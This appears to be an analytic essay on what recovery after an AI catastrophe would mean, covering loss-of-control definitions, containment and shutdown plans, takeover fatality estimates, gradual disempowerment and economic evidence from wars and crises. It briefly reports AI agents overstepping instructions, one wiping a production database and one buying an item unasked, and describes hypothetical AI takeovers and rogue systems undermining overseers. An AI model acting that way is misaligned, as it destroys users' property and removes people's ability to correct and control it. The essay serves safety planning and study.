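# What counts as recovery after an AI catastrophe

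## What is there to recover, and from what?

An AI catastrophe is a civilization-scale disaster that artificial intelligence causes or helps to cause. Some of the scenarios researchers discuss end in human extinction, which would leave nobody to recover, but in many others people survive. They might suffer terrible losses in shutting down a runaway system, see the economy collapse, or live under machines they can no longer overrule. The survivors would have to decide when the disaster was over.

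Recovery after an AI catastrophe could mean that people control AI systems and their own affairs again, that civilization has rebuilt what it lost, or that humanity's long-term prospects are as good as they were before. If all three happened together, nobody would need to choose between these definitions, but in quite a few possible aftermaths only some of them would happen.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

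In one kind of AI catastrophe, a system escapes control and people then stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Where regaining control is possible, people have two jobs, containment and neutralization. Containment stops the system from acting freely, though the system may still exist. Neutralization removes the threat, so that people can safely lift the containment. For the worst incidents, Gruetzemacher envisages an emergency shutdown of power and industrial production, which would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. Survivors would then be recovering from the shutdown as well as from the AI.

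People may survive even if they can never regain control. Gruetzemacher expects these outcomes to range from dystopia to the complete marginalization of humanity, and to last indefinitely. Other classifications have trouble placing them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts events by severity and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with extinction as the example. A permanent loss that kills few people fits neither description well, and Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment, in which people survive but lose meaningful influence over where civilization goes, out of scope because it is so uncertain. This omission is a problem for a theory of recovery, because disempowered people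 would still be alive to ask whether they had recovered.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that if AIs acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, there would be a 25% chance of human extinction. In the other 75% of cases, it guesses that around 35% of people would die, so expected deaths come to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of everyone alive. The main reason to expect survivors is that sparing people would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a faint motive to spare people might be enough.

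A faint motive to spare people would protect them much less if their deaths made the takeover easier, or if rival AIs were racing one another and could not accept the delay. One reader, replying to the notes, put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. The numbers are rough, as the notes acknowledge, but they still make survivors of a takeover a possibility worth planning for. The notes state firmly that those survivors would have lost their power. They also count as dead anyone whose mind the AIs rewired into an extremely different person without informed consent, so a count of the living could overstate how many people had survived.

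People can also lose influence gradually, without a takeover. Gruetzemacher's accidental losses of control include a long dependence on AI in which people lose survival skills, control over infrastructure, or the ability to decide together to switch the systems off. This happens over years and need not kill anyone. There may be no specific date on which it happened, which makes it difficult to compare conditions before and after.

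Civilizational collapse is a large and lasting fall in the capacities that sustain present global civilization. The entry on the subject at the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes it as a drastic fall in population or in political, economic or social complexity, across essentially the whole world and for an extended period. AI could cause this directly, or people could cause it by shutting AI down. Most writing about collapse, however, comes from a literature concerned with the larger question of whether the fall is permanent.

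### Existential catastrophe

That literature developed around the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defines an existential risk as one that threatens Earth-originating intelligent life with premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A post written for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies such risks, presents both definitions and adds Ord's clarification that nearly complete destruction also counts, so a collapse can qualify even if a remote chance of recovery remains.

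The gloss matters here. If "permanent" is strict, then anyone who recovers from an apparent existential catastrophe has thereby shown that it never was one. On Ord's looser reading, a civilization could suffer the real thing and then climb out against the odds. (How to understand "potential" is a dispute of its own, and it bears on when long-term prospects count as restored.)

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that some futures with survivors seem about as bad as extinction. A war or pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilization never returning. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. Extinction itself is catastrophic only if it comes early, because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable whatever anyone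 does.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes three outcomes that humanity could be locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world whose civilization is intact but terrible. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described the second as people living forever as foragers in a ruined environment, and the third as "a world in chains". Collapse alone does not lock humanity into either of these. Another EA Forum entry requires the collapse to be both global and irreversible, and classifies a global collapse that people can reverse as a global catastrophe, a less severe category.

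This discussion builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was very much worse, because it wipes out all the history that might have followed. But that judgement depends heavily on what the remaining 1% go on to do. If they could never rebuild anything worth having, the two wars would be much closer in badness than Parfit supposed.

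Bostrom's classification is finer than Ord's. It is based on technological maturity, meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that anyone could feasibly achieve.

| Class | What happens | Subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | None |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Unrecovered collapse: much of today's capability disappears and never returns. Plateauing: progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level. Recurrent collapse: civilization falls and recovers in an endless cycle |
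| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a dismal way that nobody can put right | Unconsummated realization: mature technology yields a small fraction of the value it could. Ephemeral realization: a good beginning that is bound to decay |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them permanently | None |

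Recurrent collapse is an odd case for a definition of recovery, because civilization rebuilds over and over and Bostrom still counts the whole sequence as an existential catastrophe. He thinks it would need a peculiar cause that is strong enough to bring down global civilization every time, too weak to wipe out humanity, and unaffected by whatever each new civilization learns from the last. The more cycles one imagines, the less likely it is that humanity neither advances beyond the cycle nor goes extinct. Bostrom also expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts an unrecovered collapse needs to explain what would stop them.

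Flawed realization is a different sort of problem because nothing need be broken. Bostrom's example is a future in which machines without conscious experience replace biological minds. Such a world could have technology that works perfectly and enormous wealth, but arguably nobody to enjoy it. Bostrom accepts that extinction and stagnation can be identified by description alone, whereas identifying flawed realization and subsequent ruination requires a value judgement. Any standard of recovery that refers to humanity's prospects therefore depends on that judgement too, and two honest observers could agree on every fact about the survivors but disagree about whether they had recovered.

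### Survival, capacity and agency

A more recent scheme describes survivors without first settling what the good future is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the state of humanity at a given time by three separate quantities:

(S_bio, C_civ, H_agency)

S_bio is biological survival. C_civ is civilizational capacity, meaning the organizational, technological, economic and institutional means of sustaining a civilization. H_agency is people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. H_agency runs from 0 to 1, but the scale is uncalibrated and shows only direction. The quantities need not share a scale, so there is no rate at which a gain in electricity output makes up for a loss of political influence.

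Each quantity has its own form of permanent failure: extinction, irreversible collapse, or permanent disempowerment. Humanity must avoid all three to escape existential catastrophe, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the separate chances of avoiding each. Multiplying assumes the dangers are independent, and they probably share causes. Suppose, for illustration, that after some disaster the chance of avoiding extinction is 90%, of avoiding irreversible collapse 80%, and of avoiding permanent disempowerment 70%. Multiplying these gives about 50%, but the chance of escaping all three would be 70% if the dangers overlapped as much as those numbers allow, and 40% if they never overlapped.

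The scheme's most useful point, made almost in passing, is that a recoverable collapse can coexist with permanent disempowerment. A society could lose most of its industry and rebuild it within a century, while AI systems make every important decision throughout and nobody has a realistic way to take those decisions back. Its capacity would have recovered, but its people would still have suffered an existential catastrophe, which someone tracking only industrial output would miss.

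Sienicki and Sienicki also hold that societies recover if they regain the capacities that a viable future needs, even if they don't recreate today's institutions or technologies. That seems right, but they set no numerical threshold for collapse, and they leave whoever applies the standard to decide which functions matter and whose agency to count. The three quantities also can't show permanence, because two societies in the same condition today may have very different chances of getting out of it.

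### Three criteria and three baselines

The competing answers are regained control, rebuilt capacity and restored prospects. Regained control means that people can again direct, replace and shut down AI systems and revise the arrangements they live under. One sign of it would be an elected assembly that can vote to switch off the system running the power grid and have it stay off. Rebuilt capacity means that population, industry, knowledge and institutions again perform the functions that were lost. For example, hospitals can get antibiotics again, whether or not the old manufacturers still exist. Restored prospects means that the expected value of humanity's future, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability, is again about what it was before the catastrophe. Survivors with poor harvests might do well by this measure if they had a very good chance of a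 long and free future.

Control is roughly what Sienicki and Sienicki call agency, and rebuilding is roughly what they call capacity. None of their quantities matches prospects, because their quantities describe a single moment and prospects concern everything after it.

The words "again" and "before" in these definitions imply a baseline, and there are at least three to choose from. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and is growing by 3% annually when a catastrophe cuts output to 60. Twenty years later, output is back at 100. The economy has recovered to its earlier level but not to its earlier trend, which would have brought output to about 180 by then.

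The remaining baseline is the future that people could have expected without the catastrophe. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives a way to picture it. Draw a curve of how much value humanity realizes at each moment, v(t), from now until humanity's end at time τ. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt

The value of changing course is the area between the old curve and the new one. Nobody knows which curve humanity was on, so the baseline has to be a probability-weighted average of many possible curves, including some dreadful ones. If the world before the catastrophe had a one-in-three chance of a ruinous war, the baseline has to include that chance.

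So this baseline can be less demanding than the trend, which carries growth forward. The trend can in turn be less demanding than the earlier level. Suppose people had been handing slightly more decisions to AI systems each year. Measured against that trend, survivors would count as having regained control even if they had less of it than before the catastrophe.

### Four invented aftermaths

Abstract criteria are easy to agree with, so it helps to test them on specific cases. The cases below are hypothetical, not forecasts.

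In the shutdown case, a rogue AI spreads widely and governments stop it by cutting power and networks. Many people die. Afterwards people govern themselves and no AI can overrule them, but industry produces only a tenth of what it did before.

In the AI-run case, by contrast, AI systems take over and then rebuild everything the takeover destroyed. The systems look after people, and people are well off, but they have no way to replace the systems or change the terms they live under.

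In the emergency-rule case, a single emergency government takes charge of the response, brings AI back under human control and gets industry running again, but it never steps down. Humans direct the AI systems, though very few people have any say in how.

The ban case looks the mildest. Control, industry and free institutions all return, and the survivors permanently ban advanced AI, which might seem sensible to them after the catastrophe. But in a passage quoted in the Convergence Analysis post, Ord says that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, irrevocably giving up further technological progress would itself be an existential catastrophe. Ord compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no suffering at the time. A ban on advanced AI gives up only part of that progress, and how much depends on what the survivors could still achieve without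 advanced AI.

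## When have people regained control?

What it takes to regain control depends on what people lost, and researchers define that loss differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. Loss of control means that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". In the next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the last condition is instead that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

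The 2025 wording defines loss of control by whether anyone can see a way to regain it, while the 2026 wording defines it by how much people would have to give up to do so. Suppose a rogue system has spread through a country's data centres, and the government knows that cutting off all electricity for a month would stop it. This is arguably not a loss of control under the 2025 wording, because there is a clear path, but it is under the 2026 wording, because a month without power would kill a great many people. Now suppose that nobody knows how to stop a system until an engineer finds a flaw and shuts it down in an afternoon. People had lost control until the discovery under the 2025 wording, but under the 2026 wording they never had, although nobody could have known that before the flaw was found.

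Neither definition specifies what must be true after a catastrophe for people to have regained control. Read literally, the 2025 definition stops applying as soon as a path to regaining control becomes clear. That is too early, because people who only have a plan for regaining control don't have control yet. The 2026 definition at least makes clear that people can regain control at a terrible cost, but it doesn't specify how much cost is extreme.

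The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader, covering the risk that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that on a literal reading this has already happened. One coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They doubt that the code's drafters meant to include such cases. If the drafters did, people lacked control before any catastrophe, and it would be odd to require survivors to meet a standard that nobody met beforehand.

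Regaining control also doesn't require shutting down every stray system. Survivors could probably live with some uncontrolled software if it was too weak to overrule them. The 2025 report compares loss of control to computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet.

### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research collected scenarios of loss of control to find out what people mean by the term. They found 40 scenarios in 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They plotted these 12 by severity and by persistence, their term for how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

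Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, meaning containable. The other four were strict, and all four involved human extinction. None fell into the third, less severe category, "deviation", which covers events that do less than about $1.4 billion of damage and are easy to stop.

The persistence of a harm is easy to confuse with the difficulty of recovering from it. Stix and colleagues compare the harm to a row of falling dominoes. Interrupting it means stopping the row partway, and standing the fallen dominoes back up is a separate task. A bounded event can therefore be over, in their sense, before any of the damage has been repaired.

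The graph has a weakness that is important here. Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On this scale, $1.4 billion scores about 62, and $550 trillion, Stix and colleagues' figure for extinction, scores 100. Each scenario gets the same score on both axes, so all of them fall on a diagonal line. No scenario can therefore be rated economically mild but permanent, which is how the AI-run case looks once the systems have finished rebuilding. Stix and colleagues accept that economic damage is an imperfect proxy and invite others to improve on it.

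### Containment, neutralization and recovery

Gruetzemacher separates the two cases in the 2026 definition, one where regaining control is impossible and one where it is extremely costly. In the impossible case, there is no response to plan, so the useful work has to happen in advance. Better security engineering might turn an impossible case into an extremely costly one, for example by ensuring that people can always shut down power stations by hand. In the extremely costly case, people contain the system, neutralize the threat and then recover.

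How people regain control depends on whether the loss is adversarial or accidental. In an adversarial loss, an AI system works to undermine human control and adapts to people's responses. Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. An accidental loss has structural causes, such as many systems interacting too fast for anyone to intervene. For these losses, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that are set up beforehand and quick to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Disconnecting the systems from each other may be enough to end the danger.

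| Severity of the incident | Adversarial loss | Accidental loss |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no serious restriction of infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, use of other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a human must approve |
| Class 1: serious restriction of infrastructure | Cutting networks and computing power, with international help | Emergency orders from regulators, splitting up national networks |
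| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries at once |

After a fast accidental loss of control, people might regain it within hours. They would reset the circuit breaker, run the systems in a restricted mode while they look for the fault, and then return to normal. But accidental loss also includes the years-long slide into dependence on AI, which Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture". A circuit breaker seems badly suited to slow capture, because tripping it would cut off services that people no longer know how to provide.

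Gruetzemacher claims that containing the AI system is enough for recovery to begin, but that if people lift containment before they have neutralized the threat, they are likely to face nearly the same danger as before. Both claims can be true because recovery can begin before it is complete. Farmers can plant crops and clinics can reopen while the system is still confined.

But containment alone gives people only weak control. Suppose that in the shutdown case governments restore electricity but have to keep the networks off, because the rogue system hasn't been neutralized and still has to be contained. No AI is overruling anyone, yet because of the AI the survivors can't choose to reconnect, as they could have before the catastrophe. Their position also depends on every later government keeping up the restrictions, including governments that don't remember what the restrictions were for.

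Gruetzemacher observes that people could make containment permanent, or could replace the affected networks and computers, which would give them nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone. Permanent containment would be safe but would leave the survivors without networks. Replacement would cost far more at the start, but the survivors could again choose whether to use networks. Replacement is clearly the better outcome on the first criterion, even ignoring the damage that long containment does.

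### Stopping, replacing and revising

Control over an AI system includes at least the powers to stop it, to replace it, and to revise the whole arrangement it is part of. People could regain some of these powers without the others.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Stopping one component may not stop the process, because several copies of a system may be running in different organisations, and people and other software may already have acted on its outputs. To intervene effectively, people need to find the process, see what it is doing, have the authority to act, and be able to isolate the right parts. They also need another way to provide the services that depend on it.

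People can't realistically stop a system they depend on unless they have something to replace it with. Suppose an AI system runs a city's water supply. The council has the legal right to switch it off and can reach the switch, but the last engineers who knew how to balance the pumps and treat the water retired ten years ago. The taps would run dry if the council switched the system off, so it never will. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this general situation, in which an organisation keeps its legal authority and physical access but has no workable alternative.

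Now suppose the city can choose among AI systems from three suppliers. It can replace any of them, which is an improvement because a supplier that behaves badly can lose the contract. But the city still can't decide that people should run the water supply, or set limits that all three suppliers refuse. To revise the arrangement, it would need the power to change which decisions it delegates, on what terms, and who answers for the results.

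Agency, as Sienicki and Sienicki understand it, can work through institutions without anyone checking each action. A society could delegate nearly all its work to machines and still be in control, provided it had both the formal right and the practical ability to take the work back.

The three powers would probably return at different speeds. People might regain the power to stop a system on the day they contain it. Training enough engineers to replace it could take a decade, and building institutions that can revise the whole arrangement might take longer. If a government announced on the day of containment that people had regained control, that would be true only of the power to stop the system.

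### Formal authority and effective influence

Both editions of the international report focus on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. The 2025 edition also describes passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or stop checking systems because they trust the results. The 2026 edition mentions passive loss in a footnote but leaves it out of its main discussion. Passive loss is hard to fit into a theory of recovery because there may be no rogue system to contain, and every machine may be doing what somebody asked it to do.

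*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen. It argues that people keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with human wishes partly through explicit influence, such as voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. The rest of their influence is implicit, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them educated, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

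If AI does the work instead, people lose their implicit influence, and their explicit influence weakens too. Strikers have no leverage if their employers don't need them back. Police and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces would not depend on their consent. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which rely on oil revenue or similar income, so they depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

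In the milder version of the scenario, people keep a good deal of wealth and elections continue. Politicians still pass laws, but they rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law is. Oversight boards still meet, but they struggle to follow what the systems are doing. In the harsher version, people have trouble meeting their basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

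Suppose a country restores its constitution after an AI catastrophe. Parliament sits again, and a new law gives it the right to switch off any AI system. This formal authority could return in a day. But suppose that AI does nearly all the work, taxes on AI companies fund the government, and machines do most of the policing. Citizens could vote again, but they would have very little power to enforce the results. Survivors of a disaster might be especially likely to end up in this position, because there would be fewer of them, rebuilding would be urgent, and AI labour might be the quickest way to do it.

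One remedy is for the government to share out the profits from AI, which would give people an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that a government funded by taxing its citizens depends on them, and this arrangement would reverse that dependence. People would need the government's goodwill to keep their income.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. A catastrophe would be a large interruption, and people who had just lived through one might resist handing over more decisions, which could stop the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. Competition would push the other way, since a country that refused AI labour might fall behind one that accepted it. I wouldn't base a forecast on either tendency, but the distinction between formal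 and effective control doesn't depend on a forecast. Rentier states already show a mild gap between the two without AI, though they are limited evidence for an extreme gap because even they need human soldiers and officials.

### Who has to hold control

Both editions of the international report define loss of control as systems operating outside *anyone's* control. If regaining control is the opposite, then control is regained as soon as one person can direct the systems, even if that person is a general who commands every AI system on Earth.

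This is a sensible way to decide whether a rogue AI is still at large, but a poor way to decide whether people control their own affairs. In the emergency-rule case, the AI systems obey the government, and so does nearly everyone else. Whatever else one thinks of rule by a narrow group, most people have not regained the power to revise the arrangements they live under. Sienicki and Sienicki's measure of agency has the same gap, since it doesn't settle how people share their influence.

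Requiring a state to hold control is stricter than accepting control by any human, because a state has offices and procedures that outlast one person. But AI systems may not be confined to one state's borders. Gruetzemacher notes that no country could manage a major incident involving widely distributed systems without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty. A country might regain full control of every machine on its territory, but AI systems in a neighbouring country that could not do the same could still cut off its trade or attack its networks.

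Requiring control by humanity broadly can be too strict a standard. Before the catastrophe, many people lived under governments they couldn't remove, and a handful of companies made most of the important decisions about AI. If recovery required every adult on Earth to have a real say, it would require something that has never existed. The word "again" in the definition of regained control suggests a more modest standard, under which control has to be about as widely shared as it was before. Someone who thinks the earlier distribution was unjust can ask for more, but they would be asking for an improvement beyond recovery.

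It seems best to use separate tests for the end of the emergency and for regained control. The emergency is over when any accountable group of people can stop the AI systems. Regained control also requires that people can change the arrangements they live under, to roughly the extent they could before the catastrophe.

### Is control worth having?

The AI-run case fails this criterion, because its people have none of the three powers, however comfortable they are. It would make no difference if the systems granted nearly every request, because the people would still be relying on permission. It would make a difference if the people could withdraw the systems' authority and have the withdrawal stick. The same machines could then go on doing the same work, and the people would be in control of a society that looked identical from outside. (Finding out which of these societies one lives in is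 a problem in itself.)

Many readers will object that control is a means to living well, and the people in the AI-run case already live well. People with control have also often started wars and persecuted minorities, and in this story they were in charge when the catastrophe began. If machines look after everyone better than human governments would, giving power back to humans would make people worse off for the sake of a principle. Some go further and welcome machines taking over. The 2025 report quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who holds that "we should not resist succession".

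Sienicki and Sienicki agree that control is not the final objective. They value it because it keeps delegated work open to scrutiny, limits and change. Being able to change an arrangement matters because nobody can be sure that it is good, and one that is good now may become bad as circumstances change. If people can't revise it, a mistake may last as long as the arrangement does, rather than only until they notice and fix it.

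An example with invented numbers shows how much harm people could do with control before it stopped being worth having. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI caretakers have a serious hidden flaw, which would destroy 10 units of value a year. If nobody can remove them for 1,000 years, the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 × 1,000 = 500 units. If people could find and correct the flaw within 30 years, the expected loss from it would be 0.05 × 10 × 30 = 15 units. But people who hold control will also misuse it, and if that destroys c units a year, it adds 1,000c to the loss. Control is then worth having only if c is less than about 0.49, which is a low limit. With a 20% chance of a flaw that destroys 50 units a year, the limit rises to 9.7.

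The answer therefore depends on how likely and how serious a hidden flaw is, and on how much damage people would do. In the AI-run case there is good reason to fear a flaw, because these systems took power by force and destroyed a great deal. Their later kindness is some evidence about their aims, but the takeover is evidence too. People may also do less damage than the objection assumes. They could keep control but leave the systems to run almost everything, and step in only when something seemed wrong. Then c would include the harm from unwise interventions, but not all the harm human government would do.

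The argument is limited because people can make irreversible mistakes too. They might use their restored control to build another dangerous system, or to give one faction power that nobody could take back. Correctability is therefore a reason to want human control only if the people in control can be corrected.

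## When has civilization been rebuilt?

Control can return long before hospitals, factories and schools do. Rebuilt capacity, the second criterion, seems easier to check than control because population and power output are measurable, but it is hard to decide how much capacity is enough.

### Where to set the threshold

Any definition of collapse implies a minimum standard for recovery. Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, counts civilization as collapsed when nearly all of the world's critical systems produce little or none of their usual output at once for more than six months. These systems are industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. By this definition, a collapse would end once a few countries had working power stations and governments again. That seems too early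 to call civilization rebuilt, since most survivors might still have neither.

A stricter test requires population or output to return to its previous level, but these measures can give different results. The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europe's population. In a later draft on technological stagnation, Rodriguez mentions the argument that it left survivors with as much as double the resources they had before. Judged by wealth per person, Europe would have looked better off because of the plague. Requiring total output to recover, on the other hand, could be too demanding. If half of humanity died, each survivor would have to produce twice as much as before to restore the old total, although they might live perfectly well on less.

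In much of the writing on collapse, recovery means the return of industrial technology. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, uses roughly today's industrial society as the endpoint. This standard suits a catastrophe that forces people back to farming by hand. It is less helpful if an AI catastrophe leaves the technology intact but kills the people who ran it, or if only one region industrializes again.

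Another possible threshold is the level at which humanity can again endanger itself, for example with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or advanced AI. Estimating humanity's long-term odds requires knowing when survivors will reach that level. But it's a strange test of rebuilding, because survivors could pass it with most of their hospitals still in ruins, much as North Korea built nuclear weapons while many of its people were short of food. A civilization that flourished without dangerous technology would never pass it.

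Sienicki and Sienicki's functional test avoids these problems because it doesn't require today's institutions or technologies. Applying it requires measuring how far each important function has fallen and specifying how much restoration would be enough. Survivors might treat infections with viruses that kill bacteria instead of with antibiotics, or settle disputes in village assemblies instead of national courts, and either could pass if it restored enough of the lost function.

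The test requires the capacities for a "viable" future, but "viable" could mean almost anything. A medieval farming society is viable if that means being able to feed itself for centuries. If "viable" means having a good chance of a great future, the test becomes the third criterion, restored prospects. The list of functions therefore has to be fairly concrete, and Rodriguez's critical systems, with medicine and education added, are a sensible start. It also matters whether people can keep the functions going, since survivors who eat tinned food from abandoned supermarkets haven't rebuilt a food supply.

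In the shutdown case, where industry produces a tenth of what it did, how close the survivors are to recovery depends on what they still make. If that includes fertilizer, medicines and spare parts for the water system, they may be closer than we would expect from total output alone.

### Level and trend

Even someone who settles on output has to choose between the old level and the old trend. Take again the economy whose output fell from 100 units to 60, and suppose that it then goes back to growing at its old rate of 3% a year. If t is the number of years since the catastrophe, then

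output = 60 × 1.03ᵗ

old trend = 100 × 1.03ᵗ

With ordinary growth, output regains its old level of 100 after a little over 17 years. But it never rejoins its old trend, because the trend grows at the same rate. Output stays at 60% of the trend, and the gap widens from 40 units to about 175 after 50 years. To rejoin the trend within 30 years, the economy would have to grow by about 4.8% a year for the whole period.

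Studies of cities and studies of national economies seem at first to conflict on whether that spell of fast growth usually occurs.

### Evidence from cities, crises and wars

Allied bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities. The cities that lost the most people tended to grow fastest afterwards, and the typical city regained its former share of Japan's population within about 15 years. Measured against its prewar growth trend, the typical city recovered more slowly, making up about three-quarters of its lost growth by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Even Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed more than 20% of the population, returned to its prewar growth path.

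Davis and Weinstein (2008), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, tested whether a large enough shock could permanently change a city's economy. They studied 114 Japanese cities and eight manufacturing industries after wartime bombing and found no sign of this. The typical city regained both its population and its share of the country's manufacturing. One likely reason is that bombing doesn't remove natural advantages, such as a harbour or a fertile plain, that attract people and firms.

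Keeping businesses out of an area for a long time may do more lasting damage than destroying it. In one Japanese city, a requisition after the war kept offices out of the central business district, and a rival centre grew up elsewhere. The old district never regained its prewar position after the requisition ended. If survivors of an AI catastrophe have to keep networks off for years, the requisition may be a closer parallel than the wartime bombing.

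A city's overall recovery can also hide losses within it. According to *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, Tokyo as a whole recovered from the firebombing, but modest local disadvantages persisted for decades.

The evidence on national output is gloomier. In *Growth Dynamics* (2008), Cerra and Saxena studied a large set of rich and poor countries and found that output partly rebounded after civil wars but not significantly after financial crises. In a later summary, *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018), they put the lasting loss of output at 5% after balance-of-payments crises and 10% after banking crises, in a sample of 190 countries. They also found permanent losses after every type of recession, using data from 1974 to 2012.

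In a comment, Mueller (2012) objected to how *Growth Dynamics* coded civil wars. With the coding corrected, the average civil war reduces output by 18%, more than any other type of crisis in the paper. The correction raises the estimated loss from civil wars, but it doesn't change the evidence against the idea that economies return to trend after a banking crisis.

These findings are compatible with the Japanese ones, because the Japanese studies measured each city's share of a national total. If every city in a country became permanently 30% poorer, no city's share would change. A bombed city can regain its share even if the country remains below its old trend.

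Studies of national output after wars disagree. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compares output in 60 countries since 1870 with each country's prewar trend. It finds that for a war with casualties equal to 2% of the local population, output in the country where the fighting happened was almost 10% below trend after four years and about 5% below after eight, and took about 12 years to recover fully.

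Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *The Economic Consequences of War*, compared countries involved in 135 conflicts over the past 75 years with countries that stayed at peace, and found no recovery after a decade. Output in the countries at war was 3.3% lower at the start and 16% lower ten years later. They think the main cause is that war destroys the assets firms borrow against, so firms can't finance reconstruction. Domestic credit fell by 20%.

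Part of this disagreement may come from the baseline. A country can return to its own old trend and still fall behind peaceful countries if their growth has sped up. The ten-year window also ends before the 12 years that Federle and colleagues think a full recovery takes, but this can't be the whole explanation, because by the eighth year the gap is closing in one study and widening in the other. The samples also differ, since Benmelech and Monteiro cover more poor countries, where investment falls much further.

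Given this evidence, requiring a return to the old growth trend seems too demanding a test of rebuilt capacity. If ordinary recessions cause permanent losses, a society held to that test might never count as recovered from a bank failure. It seems better to require only a return to the old level of function, and to count the lost growth when judging humanity's prospects.

An AI catastrophe would make the old trend especially misleading. It might follow years of rapid growth that depended on the systems people had to shut down, and survivors would be unlikely to match that growth without them. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Cerra and Saxena found that people were too optimistic about growth before financial crises.

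All this evidence comes from places surrounded by a working world. About 80% of Japan's 300 or so larger cities were almost untouched, and most people who left the bombed ones were refugees who could come back. Federle and colleagues found that trade balances worsened for most of the period in countries where wars took place, which means those countries drew on resources from abroad. After a global collapse, there would be no outside resources to draw on. The losses would also be far larger, and we can't learn much about a 90% fall in output from a study of 10% falls.

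The evidence has gaps even for ordinary wars. Blattman and Miguel (2009) reviewed the research in *Civil War* and concluded that some economies recover quickly, while harm to people's health and skills seems to last longer. They judged the evidence weakest on institutions, technology and social norms, which are a large part of what the functional test covers.

### After a global collapse

Rodriguez considers whether anyone would be left to rebuild after catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% or 99.99% of people. She thinks extinction within about a generation is exceedingly unlikely in the first case, very unlikely in the second and fairly unlikely in the third, which would leave about 800,000 survivors. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

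Rodriguez is optimistic partly because of what she calls the grace period, a span of one to ten years when some survivors could live on leftover food and goods while they learned to farm or fish. Another reason is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose 8 million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same chance for each, it rises to 45%, but Rodriguez doubts that groups so large would be that likely to die out.

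The independence assumption is reasonable for droughts and local epidemics, which affect only some places. It is much less reasonable if a hostile AI is still active, because the same system could attack many groups. Rodriguez's reassuring calculation therefore applies best once people have contained the AI.

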